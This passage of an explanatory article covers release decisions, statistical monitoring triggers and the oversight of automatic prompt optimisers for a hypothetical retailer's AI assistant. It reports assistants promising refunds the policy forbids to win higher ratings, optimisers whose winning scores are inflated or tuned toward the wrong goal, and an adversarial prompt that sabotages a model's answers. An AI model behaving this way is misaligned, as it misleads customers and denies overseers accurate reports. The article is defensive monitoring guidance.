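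*A named person decides and records the reason.* This person settles the cases that testing leaves unclear, and their bonus or promotion shouldn't depend on the metric in question. The head of ChatGPT at OpenAI oversaw the April update when the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that six months later he circulated a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily users.

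OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions for the company's most severe risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A retailer can do this more simply by having the head of support, who is responsible for customer ratings, give an opinion and the operations director decide.

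The record should include the scores, the objection in the reader's own words, the reason for the decision and the result that would prove the decision wrong. After a year, the retailer could count how many objections were justified, replace the invented 23% with a real figure, and use it to decide whether to give its readers' judgment more or less weight.

### Three forbidden refunds in 200 responses

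In this invented example, the retailer gives half its customers a friendlier system prompt. The average rating rises from 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, which is more than chance would explain. Readers then check one response from each of 200 randomly chosen conversations that used the new prompt. Three of the responses promise refunds that the returns policy forbids.

The observed rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with so few faults and gives a lower limit below zero. The exact binomial method gives an interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a sample of 200 would contain three or more faults only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, the sample would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

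| | Lower limit | Best estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 0.3% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Forbidden promises a day, if all 5,000 conversations used the new prompt | 16 | 75 | 216 |
| Daily cost at £20 each | £320 | £1,500 | £4,320 |

The forbidden promises may also explain part of the better ratings. Suppose customers who would have given two stars when refused a refund now give five. If they leave ratings as often as everyone else, a three-star increase in 1.5% of conversations raises the average by 0.045, nearly half of the improvement.

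The readers can't yet say that the edit caused the fault. Suppose they also read 200 responses from the old prompt and find no forbidden promises. If both prompts were equally likely to produce them, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that all three came from the new prompt. But each promise breaks the policy whatever caused it, so the retailer has reason to stop the release before finding out.

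| Rule | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go by metrics alone | Release | About 75 forbidden promises a day |
| Go by readers alone | Block | No release until the readers are satisfied, even if the old prompt has the same fault |
| Either can block | Block | The higher ratings can't cancel the objection |
| The objection must become a test | Block for up to two working days | The test decides whether the block continues |
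| A named person decides | Probably block | The operations director weighs £1,500 a day against 0.1 of a star and records the reason |

Following the last three rules together, the team tests both prompts on 100 questions, which a colleague writes as if from customers who aren't entitled to a refund. The new prompt makes 14 forbidden promises and the old one makes two. If a tenth of all conversations raise such questions, the new prompt would make about 70 forbidden promises a day and the old one ten. The retailer keeps the new prompt blocked, and has also found a fault in the live prompt.

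The author then adds "Check the returns policy before you mention a refund", and the revised prompt passes all 100 cases. The true failure rate on such questions could still be as high as about 3%, or 15 false refund promises a day, so the operations director approves a staged rollout and asks for a new A/B test. If the average rating settles near 4.15, about half of the original gain probably came from promising refunds that the shop would not pay.

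## Monitoring after release and the alarms that force a review

Tests before release miss some faults, and others appear later, so the hypothetical retailer needs triggers, which are monitored conditions that require a review when they are met. A good trigger fires soon after something goes wrong and rarely fires otherwise, but making a trigger fire sooner usually causes more false alarms.

There is no accepted standard for what to monitor after release or what should trigger a review. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that NIST's AI centre held in 2025 for more than 250 people. Participants wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. They also said it was often unclear what to monitor, or what to do after finding an anomaly. The report lists these problems but does not recommend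 methods, so each company has to design its own triggers.

### The parts of a trigger

| Part | What the retailer must decide | Its complaint trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What the software counts | Conversations that lead to a complaint |
| Baseline | What is normal | 2%, from ten ordinary weeks |
| Threshold | How far from normal is too far | 130 complaints |
| Window | The period it covers | One day |
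| Person | Whom the software alerts | The head of support, or whoever is on call |
| First action | What happens before that person looks | Any rollout in progress pauses |

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, puts the statistical parts into one formula:

τ = the first time t at which W_t > b

Here W_t is a number the software calculates from the data up to time t, b is the threshold, and τ is the time of the alarm. The team sets b according to how often it can tolerate an alarm when nothing has changed. Xie suggests that an alarm could lead to human review, an audit, a fallback system or the suspension of one feature.

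A baseline can contain the fault that the trigger should catch. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models' performance declined from the first turn of a conversation, before a monitor had collected any baseline data. If the retailer's assistant has always given poor answers late in long conversations, those answers are part of the baseline and won't set off a complaint trigger.

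Complaints can also arrive late, because a customer may not discover for a week that a promised refund isn't coming. The retailer should link each complaint to the date and prompt version of the conversation that caused it, and treat its latest counts as incomplete. The calculations below don't account for this delay.

The software can roll back a prompt before anyone looks, or wait for a person to decide. Rolling back first makes sense if the prompt changed recently, the previous version worked well, and a needless rollback would do little harm. A day's delay in rolling back the friendlier prompt that led to promises of forbidden refunds would have cost the retailer about £1,500. Waiting also requires somebody to be awake, and Grok's faulty update stayed live for 16 hours. But a rollback won't help if the provider's model has changed, and the earlier version may be faulty too, as OpenAI's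 was in April 2025.

Airbnb lets software shut down an experiment on its own only when the damage is large. In *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues describe a system that releases a change to more and more users in stages. It shuts down an experiment if a metric falls by more than 20% and the adjusted p-value is 0.01 or less, so chance alone would rarely produce such a fall. The system monitors only the first 24 hours, after which a slower, more complete analysis takes over. In about a year as the default, it helped prevent dozens of incidents.

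Switching off an assistant also requires people who can do its work. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) warns that health workers can lose skills as they come to rely on a model, which makes the model hard to take offline when its performance falls. The paper recommends regular practice without AI. The retailer would need enough trained staff to handle at least the most urgent conversations.

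### Totals and single events

Some complaints are normal, so a trigger on complaints needs a statistical threshold. Other events should never happen, so a single occurrence is enough to require a review. The retailer could start with these triggers.

| Signal | Threshold | Whom the software or staff alert | Action before a person looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 130 in a day | Head of support | Pause any rollout |
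| Refusals to answer | Twice the usual share in an hour | Engineer on call | Pause any rollout |
| Cost of running the model | 50% above the same hour last week | Engineer on call | Enforce a spending cap |
| A dangerous answer about product safety | One | Engineer on call and safety manager | Send safety questions to staff |
| A press report about the assistant | One | Operations director | None |
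| Live prompt differs from the approved one | One | Engineer on call | Restore the approved prompt |

Single-event triggers can give false alarms too. If a model judge wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 as dangerous, the retailer will get five false alarms a day. A person can check five conversations in ten minutes, so this is acceptable if the automatic response does little harm, such as sending safety questions to staff for ten minutes. It would be unacceptable if each alarm shut down the whole assistant.

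The faults the retailer can detect depend on how it groups its data. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model for three kinds of summary. Each kind omits information too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern, but the combined errors show that the model struggles with long inputs. Combining data can also hide a problem. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild decline in one measure of quality for one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, but one that tracked each topic separately did. The retailer should therefore count serious errors across all its prompts, and count complaints both by topic and in total.

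### Working out a control limit

A control limit is the highest or lowest value that ordinary variation should produce, except on rare days. A common choice is three standard deviations from the baseline. For a complaint rate of 2% in 5,000 conversations, the standard deviation is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000) ≈ 0.198%

The upper limit is 2% + 3 × 0.198%, or about 2.6%, so the trigger fires at 130 or more complaints. If the true rate stays at 2%, it will fire on about one day in 480.

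Suppose a bad edit raises the true complaint rate to 2.5%. The average day now has 125 complaints, which is below the 130 needed to fire the trigger. Each day has about a 34% chance of reaching 130, so the trigger takes about three days to fire on average. By then the edit has caused about 75 extra complaints.

This calculation assumes that customers complain independently and that the underlying rate is the same every day. But one broken-down delivery van can cause 30 complaints, and Mondays may be worse than Thursdays. Anthropic found early complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation. The retailer should compare the formula with its own records. If daily rates have typically varied by 0.3 points around the average, the three-standard-deviation limit should be 2.9%.

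The retailer can also test a trigger on old data before switching it on. Airbnb's *It Wasn’t a Culture Problem* describes a tool that does this for engineers' alerts. In its example, a proposed alert would have fired once a day, so the engineer raised the threshold until the alert no longer fired on the old data. The retailer should include at least one past incident in such a test, because a threshold high enough to prevent every alarm would also miss real faults.

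### How long a staged rollout should last

In a rollout to 5% of traffic, with 250 conversations and about five complaints a day, the three-standard-deviation limit on the daily complaint rate is about 4.7%, so the trigger fires at 12 complaints in a day.

If the true rate rises to 2.5%, the exact binomial probability of 12 or more complaints in 250 conversations is 2.47%, so the average wait for an alarm is 1 / 0.0247, or about 40 days.

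| True complaint rate | Average wait with 5,000 conversations a day | Average wait with 250 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (a false alarm) | 480 days | 200 days |
| 2.5% | 3 days | 40 days |
| 3% | 1 day | 13 days |
| 4% | 1 day | 3 days |

With the small rollout, a fault does less harm each day, but a moderate fault can go on so long before the alarm that much of the benefit is lost. At 2.5%, it causes about 50 extra complaints before the alarm, compared with about 75 at full traffic.

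A two-day rollout at 5% therefore has only about an even chance of catching a prompt that doubles the complaint rate. A week gives a 92% chance of catching the doubling, but only a 16% chance of catching a rise to 2.5%. The retailer should decide what size of fault each stage must catch and set the stage's length accordingly. For example, it could spend a week at 5% looking for a doubling, then move to 25%, where detecting a rise to 2.5% takes about 14 days on average. If two weeks is too long for a minor edit, the retailer can accept that it will find smaller faults after full release.

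Reading responses is more useful than counting complaints in the first stage. If 2% of conversations concern product safety, a 5% rollout produces five of them a day, and one person can read them all.

Airbnb made a similar compromise between speed and sensitivity several years ago. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three rules for sending an experiment to affected teams for review:

- The impact rule escalates an experiment if a metric falls by more than a threshold t.
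- The power rule requires enough data to bring the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, below a fraction of t, such as 0.8.
- The third rule escalates any statistically significant fall, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

Airbnb set a higher threshold t when fewer users saw a change, so that small experiments could finish about as quickly as large ones. About 25 experiments a month went to review, and roughly five of those were stopped. The other 20 or so weren't necessarily false alarms, since teams may have accepted a real loss in one metric for a gain in another.

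With a threshold of a half-point rise in the complaint rate, the retailer would meet the 0.8 power rule after about five days at 5% of traffic. The rule keeps the retailer from deciding with almost no data, but meeting it is poor evidence that a prompt is safe. A harmless prompt would still exceed the threshold about 11% of the time, and a prompt that raised the complaint rate by exactly half a percentage point would exceed it only half the time.

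### Adding up small increases

The daily limit ignores what happened yesterday. Four days with 120 complaints each never reach 130, though together they are strong evidence of a problem. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is today's number of complaints, and S starts at zero. The allowance k lies between the normal count and the count the team wants to detect. The software raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Whenever S would fall below zero, the formula sets it to zero, so a long good period can't offset a later bad one.

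The retailer could use k = 112 and h = 20 to detect a rise from 100 to 125 complaints a day. These are invented counts for five days.

| Day | Complaints | Complaints minus 112 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 121 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 118 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 109 | −3 | 12 |
| 5 | 122 | 10 | 22, so the alarm fires |

No single day reached 130. After the review, the team sets the total back to zero.

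With these settings, false alarms come about once in 500 days, about as often as with the daily limit. At full traffic, the average time to detect a rise to 2.5% falls only from 2.9 days to about 2.2. In a small rollout of 250 conversations a day, with k = 5.6 and h = 13, it falls much more, from 40 days to about 18, and false alarms stay roughly as rare as before.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that, in theory, CUSUM approaches the shortest possible detection delay as the permitted false-alarm rate becomes very small. The paper used a version of CUSUM to detect where a model starts making things up within a single response. Among the cases it caught, this version needed 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onset, compared with 31 for a simpler method with the same false-alarm rate.

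That guarantee depends on knowing what the signal looks like before and after the change. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* set a CUSUM's thresholds on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM detected only 6 of 18 declining conversations on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. Whenever the retailer adopts a new model, it should therefore check that the model works acceptably and then recalculate its baselines and limits.

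### False alarms from many metrics and repeated tests

If the retailer tests 20 independent metrics every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% a day. That means false alarms on about 234 days a year. Suppose there are also 12 real faults a year, and each sets off an alarm on a different day.

| Limit for each metric | Days a year with a false alarm | Share of alarm days with a real fault |
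|---|---|---|
| 5% test | 234 | 5% |
| Three standard deviations | 15 | 44% |

The second row assumes that each metric gives false alarms as rarely as the complaint rate does. At £50 a review, the 234 false alarms cost £11,700 a year, which the retailer could probably afford. The greater danger is that, with 19 false alarms for every real one, the head of support will start closing alerts without reading them.

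Metrics tend to move together. A postal strike could raise complaints, costs and transfers to staff on the same morning. The software should combine alerts that arrive together into one review, and the retailer should remove metrics that nobody would act on.

Raising every threshold makes real faults harder to detect, so it isn't a complete solution. Spotify describes this problem on the website of Confidence, the experiment platform it sells. The main risk is a false success when a metric is meant to show that a change helped, but missed damage when the metric is meant to catch harm. A team that adds more of these protective metrics therefore needs a larger sample to keep the same chance of catching every kind of damage.

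Repeated testing causes more false alarms, even with a single metric. An ordinary test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the team collects a planned amount of data and tests it once. Suppose the retailer tests all the data so far at the end of each day and stops as soon as the result is significant. Its chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five days and 25% after 20. If it continued forever, it would eventually get one, because random variation could produce a significant result each time it tested.

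Li measured this problem in a common method for monitoring model judges, which re-runs an ordinary test on recent data after every new observation. The method gave false alarms in 75% of simulated streams from one data set and 67% from another, though nothing had changed in any of them.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

Some tests stay valid however often the team looks and whenever it stops. One kind works like a series of fair bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. The retailer starts with an imaginary £1 and updates it after every conversation:

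- After a complaint, it multiplies the money by 1.25, which is 2.5% divided by 2%.
- After a conversation without one, it multiplies the money by about 0.995, which is 97.5% divided by 98%.

If the true complaint rate is 2%, these bets neither gain nor lose on average, since 0.02 × 1.25 + 0.98 × 0.9949 = 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to one in 20. The retailer can therefore check the total after every conversation and raise an alarm at £20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole rollout.

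If the true rate is 2.5%, the money reaches £20 after about 5,000 conversations on average. That takes about a day at full traffic or three weeks in a 5% rollout. But the bet suits only rises of about that size. If the rate rises to just 2.2%, the money tends to shrink, and the alarm may never fire.

This test works well for a rollout, which has a definite beginning, but it is slow to detect a fault that appears months later, because by then the money has shrunk to almost nothing and takes a long time to recover. The CUSUM is essentially the same bet, except that it resets the money to £1 whenever it falls below that. It finds late faults faster, but it will eventually give a false alarm. The retailer could use the betting test for each rollout and a CUSUM for everyday monitoring.

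Li's betting test gave false alarms in only 3% of the streams where ordinary tests did badly. Uber uses a related method to monitor software rollouts. It calculates a range for the difference between users with and without the change that stays valid even when checked continuously. Uber stops monitoring when the rollout reaches its planned sample size. If it has found no sign of harm beyond a set threshold by then, it considers the rollout safe.

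Complaints are easy to count, but someone has to judge whether an answer was correct. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many from a language model. In its question-answering test, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target at every step. The retailer could set a lower target, but that would delay detection.

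### User reports and random audits

Ratings and reports come from a small and unrepresentative group of users. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes et al., 2026) studied an assistant inside a medical centre's patient-record system. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Registered nurses rated responses much more often than residents (doctors in training), although residents used the assistant frequently. If more nurses start using such a system, its average rating may change even if the responses stay the same.

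At the same response rate, the retailer would get 80 ratings a day. In the later months of the hospital study, about 39% of the rated responses got a thumbs-down. With that baseline, the retailer's three-standard-deviation limit would be about 55% thumbs-down, so even a large fall in quality might not set off an alarm. Automatic pop-up surveys may not help. Participants in NIST's workshops expected that people would ignore them, or that only unhappy users would respond.

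The content of user reports is more useful than their number. One customer's report that the assistant recommended a recalled heater is enough for an immediate review. For less serious faults, the retailer can set a low threshold for review, such as three similar reports in a week. The retailer should also let staff report problems, since they handle the conversations that the assistant passes on.

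Some faults produce neither complaints nor reports. A customer who wrongly believes that a faulty kettle qualifies only for store credit may thank the assistant and leave. The main protection against such faults is a weekly audit, in which somebody reads a random sample of conversations whether or not an alarm has fired.

Suppose the retailer audits 50 conversations a week, which takes about 100 minutes. A fault that affects 0.5% of conversations, or 25 a day, has a 22% chance of appearing in one week's sample and a 96% chance of appearing within 13 weeks. Audits are too slow to replace triggers, but they can find faults that nobody thought to measure, and each fault found may suggest a new trigger.

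Medicine has long used routine checks of this kind. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares monitoring after release to regular quality control on medical imaging equipment. In its division of the work, the companies that develop a product watch for changes in the system, and the hospitals that adopt the product watch how it affects care. The retailer and its model provider could divide the work similarly, but only the retailer can check answers against its returns policy.

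The retailer should never cancel an audit just because no alarms have gone off. The alarms may have stopped working, for example because an engineer renamed a field in the complaint database. Once a month, staff can feed invented complaints into a copy of the monitoring system and check that it alerts the right person.

### Finding the cause of a shift

An alarm shows that a number has changed, but the cause may be the prompt, the model, the documents, the customers or the way the retailer measures quality. If the prompt is not the cause, rolling it back wastes time and leaves the real fault in place.

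The first step is to check the prompt log for recent changes. Qiu, Teng and colleagues describe similar records at Airbnb in *Safeguarding Dynamic Configuration Changes at Scale*. Those records cover settings that engineers can change without releasing new software, and they also show whom each change affected. The retailer's prompt log should appear on the same timeline as its complaint chart.

But a change just before an alarm may be a coincidence, and some changes leave no record that the retailer can see. *Test Before You Deploy* cites faults that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, including routing errors that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. The interface that businesses used did not change. Without more information from the provider, a company may be unable to tell whether a shift in the system's behaviour comes from a new model, a new safety policy, a server fault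 or ordinary randomness.

A better method is to keep something constant for comparison. If the retailer still has a tenth of its customers on the old prompt, a lasting difference between the groups suggests that the new prompt is the cause. The retailer could also run a fixed evaluation suite on the old prompt every night. Badagi and colleagues advise running evaluations continuously and investigating when the trend gets worse.

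| What the retailer sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Complaints rise on the new prompt but not the old one | The prompt |
| Complaints rise on both, and the nightly score falls | The model, its servers or the documents |
| Complaints rise on both, the nightly score is steady, and customers ask about different things | The traffic |
| A model judge's scores fall, even on old answers that people have already marked | The judge |

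If the documents may have caused the fault, the team can rerun the nightly tests with last month's help-centre pages. If the prompt and model changed on the same day, the team can test the same questions on all four combinations of old and new prompts and models. A fault that appears only with the new prompt on the new model is caused by the two changes together.

Changes in traffic can explain part of a shift. The invented figures below cover the weeks before and after a new prompt went live just after Christmas.

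| Topic | Conversations a day before | Complaints before | Conversations a day after | Complaints after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 1,400 | 91 (6.5%) |
| Everything else | 4,000 | 50 (1.25%) | 3,600 | 45 (1.25%) |
| Total | 5,000 | 100 (2%) | 5,000 | 136 (2.7%) |

If the complaint rate for each topic had stayed the same, the larger number of returns would have produced 115 complaints. So 15 of the 36 extra complaints came from the change in traffic, and 21 came from a higher complaint rate among customers asking about returns. The team still has to find out why that rate rose. The prompt may be the cause, but people returning unwanted presents without a receipt may also be harder to satisfy.

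The cause can lie outside the AI system. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a conventional statistical model that the Israeli health organisation Clalit used to predict which patients would need hospital care. Clalit monitored the model's inputs as well as its outputs, and in mid-2023 the input monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test, which Clalit traced to a new laboratory kit. After 18 months, the change would have moved nearly 10% of patients' risk scores by more than 0.1%. The retailer could similarly track the topics and lengths of customers' messages.

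When a model judge supplies the scores, a shift in them may come from a change in the judge rather than the product. To detect this, Li has the current judge regularly re-score a few answers from a fixed set that people have already marked. Because those answers never change, a shift in their scores can come only from the judge. Li tested this with 200 answers and a judge that had received stricter instructions. The system correctly attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one data set and in all 120 on the other. But with only 50 answers, checked a quarter as often, it usually attributed the shift to the product in a similar test.

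A more lenient judge can be harder to notice, because its higher scores may hide a real decline and stop the alarm from going off. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that clinical users record the judge's version, keep audit logs, and regularly recheck its verdicts. If the retailer re-marks ten answers a night from a fixed set of 200, it will get through the set in 20 days.

The team may not find the cause quickly. If customers are being harmed, it should first limit the damage, for example by sending questions about returns to staff, and then change one thing at a time.

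## Prompts rewritten by software

People write all eight of the invented retailer's weekly edits, but software can also write prompt changes. A prompt optimiser generates many wordings, tests them and keeps the one that scores best. Some agents also rewrite their own stored instructions as they work. The reviewer has more edits to check and no author to question, and the optimiser's winning test score is probably too high.

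### How an optimiser works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that uses a language model to learn from earlier prompts' failures. The team supplies a starting prompt, a set of cases, and a scoring method that also returns comments, such as "the answer omits the deadline". GEPA then works like this:

1. It divides the cases into a practice set and a validation set, which it uses to compare prompts.
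2. It picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt. Later it chooses among prompts that got the best score on at least one validation case, so that the search doesn't get stuck refining a single idea.
3. It runs that prompt on a few practice cases and records the answers, scores and comments.
4. A language model reads these records and rewrites the prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few cases. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the validation set.
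6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

One system expanded a nine-word starting prompt into a page of advice on searching for whatever the first document had left out. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score on separate test questions rose from 53.0 to 65.2 across six tasks.

Software can rewrite prompts cheaply, and nobody has to read the intermediate versions. Han and Kim (2026) ran optimisers 54 times for *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, and the whole study cost $88.

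### Agents that edit their own instructions

An agent can also learn from its own work. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), an agent keeps a "playbook" of advice. It attempts a task, reviews what went well or badly, and adds what it learned. Rewriting the whole playbook each time can gradually erase useful detail, so the method makes small additions and corrections instead.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and updates an agent's memory. Developers choose whether the updates take effect automatically or wait for review. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a log shows which agent and session produced each memory, and developers can restore earlier versions.

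These updates count as prompt changes too. If the retailer's assistant saves a note on what it learned from each complaint, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 100 notes a day would need over three hours. A note can also repeat a mistake that reviewers have already caught elsewhere. After several customers accept store credit for unwanted presents, the assistant might save "Offer store credit after 30 days" and then apply it to faulty kettles.

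Untested lessons can make an agent worse. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested "skills", which are packs of instructions for particular kinds of task. Compared with having no skills, agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they wrote themselves and 18.2 to 24.8 points higher with skills curated by people. But software that repeatedly improves skills can do much better than agents writing their own. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 60.7% on the same benchmark with skills improved this way, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with none and 42.9% with self-written skills that were not repeatedly improved.

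### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the retailer's optimiser produces 50 prompts, each of which would answer 80% of customers' questions correctly. It tests each prompt on 100 cases. Chance makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points

The highest of 50 independent values from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The expected winning score is therefore about:

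80% + 2.25 × 4 points = 89%

The winning prompt is no better than the other 49. A single prompt of this quality has only a 1.3% chance of scoring 89% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 50 will do so is 47%.

| Prompts compared | Expected winning score with 100 cases | Expected winning score with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 84% | 81% |
| 16 | 87% | 82% |
| 50 | 89% | 83% |

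The inflation is smaller if all the prompts run on the same cases, because an easy set of cases raises every prompt's score. If any two prompts get different results on only 10 of the 100 cases, the expected winning score is about 85%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it arises whenever someone chooses a prompt and reports its performance on the same data, so it also affects people who try several wordings by hand. The score used to choose a prompt isn't independent evidence for it, so the retailer should score the old prompt and the winner on cases that the optimiser never used. In this example, the winner would average 80% on those cases.

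In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect by running GEPA with 16 validation cases and then scoring the results on 600 unused ones.

| Task | Gain on the validation cases | Gain on unused cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting general questions by type | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' questions | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School maths | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

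With 256 validation cases, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate, but it didn't lead to detectably better prompts.

The retailer's prompt already works fairly well, so a test that began with a good prompt is more relevant. In that test, GEPA's 16 validation cases showed gains of 25 points on both sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused cases removed the average bias in their own optimisation loops, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

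A reviewer can also ask how large a gain chance alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a GEPA run whose best prompt gained 1.3 points on the validation cases, less than the 2.6 points typically gained by picking the best of nine equally good prompts. Another run gained 6.0 points, more than the 1.9 typically gained by picking the best of three. Most of the 6.0-point gain held up on separate test questions.

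### What automatic edits break

Several studies from 2026 measure regressions from automatic updates. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, an optimiser's final prompt for a legal task fixed eight of 49 answers and broke nine, though some of these may have changed by chance. Over 17 runs, scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases.

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes an agent that proposed 2,306 rules for itself, of which automatic checks rejected 46%. The checks made 383 of these rejections by replaying earlier tasks. In 211 of those, the rule fixed the failure that had prompted it but made the agent worse at something it was supposed to keep doing well.

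The most careful of these studies, by Han and Kim, began with an alarming result that turned out to have a simple cause. They prompted a model to answer in a strict data format, cite its sources, keep answers short and admit when it couldn't answer. Three optimisers then rewrote the prompts to improve accuracy alone. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, but the answers broke the rules on citations, length and admitting ignorance much more often.

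Nearly all the new citation violations came from responses that were cut off. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning first, and with a limit of 200 tokens, 14% to 47% of responses ended before any answer appeared. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the cut-offs disappeared and accuracy rose further. The retailer could have the same problem if its chat window cuts off long messages and its optimiser's tests don't.

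### What a reader can see in the wording

Reading the new prompts would probably not have revealed that fault, because they kept the key phrase of each requirement in 61 of 63 cases. Even under the original prompt, the model rarely followed the instruction to write only the data. It usually added formatting marks around the data, which software can strip out. Under the new prompts, it often wrote its reasoning first.

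GEPA's prompts are in ordinary English, but other methods can produce stranger text. Neumann and colleagues cite research that found automatically generated prompts hard to interpret, including some "remarkably different from anything a human practitioner would be likely to generate".

Even plain wording can have effects a reader wouldn't predict. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal so that it searched for harmless-looking additions that made a model fail. It found a prompt that mentioned, among other trivia, that honey never spoils. With that prompt, GPT-5 Mini's score on competition maths fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer.

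Reading a rewritten prompt can still reveal that the optimiser worked towards the wrong goal. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a guide produced with the consultancy Bain, shows an automatic loop improving a prompt for summarising drug documents. The final prompt includes "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize". One of the automatic graders rewarded similarity to the source, and the rewriting model was instructed to avoid paraphrasing. Anyone who read the final prompt would see that it was no longer a prompt for summarising.

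### Where OpenAI places people

In OpenAI's loop, four automatic graders score each summary, and a model rewrites the prompt after a failure. People can rate summaries and write comments, and engineers get an alert if the loop runs out of retries. OpenAI advises having a person approve new prompts in real use, but its sample code has no such step.

An approver might catch a replacement prompt that scores lower than the original, as happened in the sample run. On the first document, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed, while its replacement averaged 0.762 and passed. The rule accepts any prompt that passes three of the four graders, whatever its average.

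The code also differs from OpenAI's description, which says that the loop ends by restoring the prompt with the highest total score. The code restores the most recent prompt that passed, although both rules would have chosen the same prompt in the sample run. The guide's GEPA example takes its validation cases from the training set without removing them, so the optimiser can tune prompts on the same cases used to choose the final one. Anyone who approves an automatic loop should therefore check its code as well as its description.

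OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* lets the developer decide how much to automate. It suggests that developers commonly start by approving each change, then automate more as they come to trust the tests.

### Three ways to approve automatic edits

| Arrangement | What a person approves | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each edit | Every new wording | A person can reject an edit that passes every test | Reviewers may fall behind or stop reading |
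| Approval of bounds | The objective, the limits and the test set | Good edits can go live in minutes | A gap in the tests can let many bad edits through |
| Ordinary code changes | A proposed change and its test results | Software's edits get the same checks and records as people's | Reviewers' time still limits the pace |

*AskALCF* (2026) describes a support system for supercomputer users. Experts correct the system's mistakes and explain their corrections, and the system turns these explanations into proposed changes. A change can go live only if the cases it targets improve, a set of control cases stays stable, and a human reviewer approves it.

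In *Building scalable AI agents with modular prompt transpilation*, Google engineer Mahesh (2026) proposes treating an agent's prompt edits as ordinary code changes. After solving a new kind of problem, the agent drafts a file of instructions and submits it without altering its live prompt. Software assembles the full prompt from its parts and checks for missing files, undefined placeholders and parts that include each other in a loop. A person then reads the change, runs the evaluations and merges it. Mahesh gives no results from using this design.

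Approving bounds is the only one of these arrangements that removes the reviewer from each release. It resembles the change plans that US regulators authorise for medical devices. The invented retailer could approve these bounds for three months:

- Objective: more correct answers to questions about orders and deliveries.
- Limits: the optimiser may edit only the delivery instructions, which must stay under 800 words. It can't touch refunds, product safety, tools or stored notes.
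- Tests: no failures on 60 safety cases, and a better score than the old prompt on 300 delivery cases that the optimiser has never used.
- Pace: one release a week, starting with 5% of traffic.
- Stopping: any alarm restores the last version that a person approved and switches off the optimiser.

The bounds need the same level of review as the riskiest edit they allow. The retailer should also replace the 300 cases after each release decision, because reusing them would make them part of the selection process and gradually inflate their scores too.

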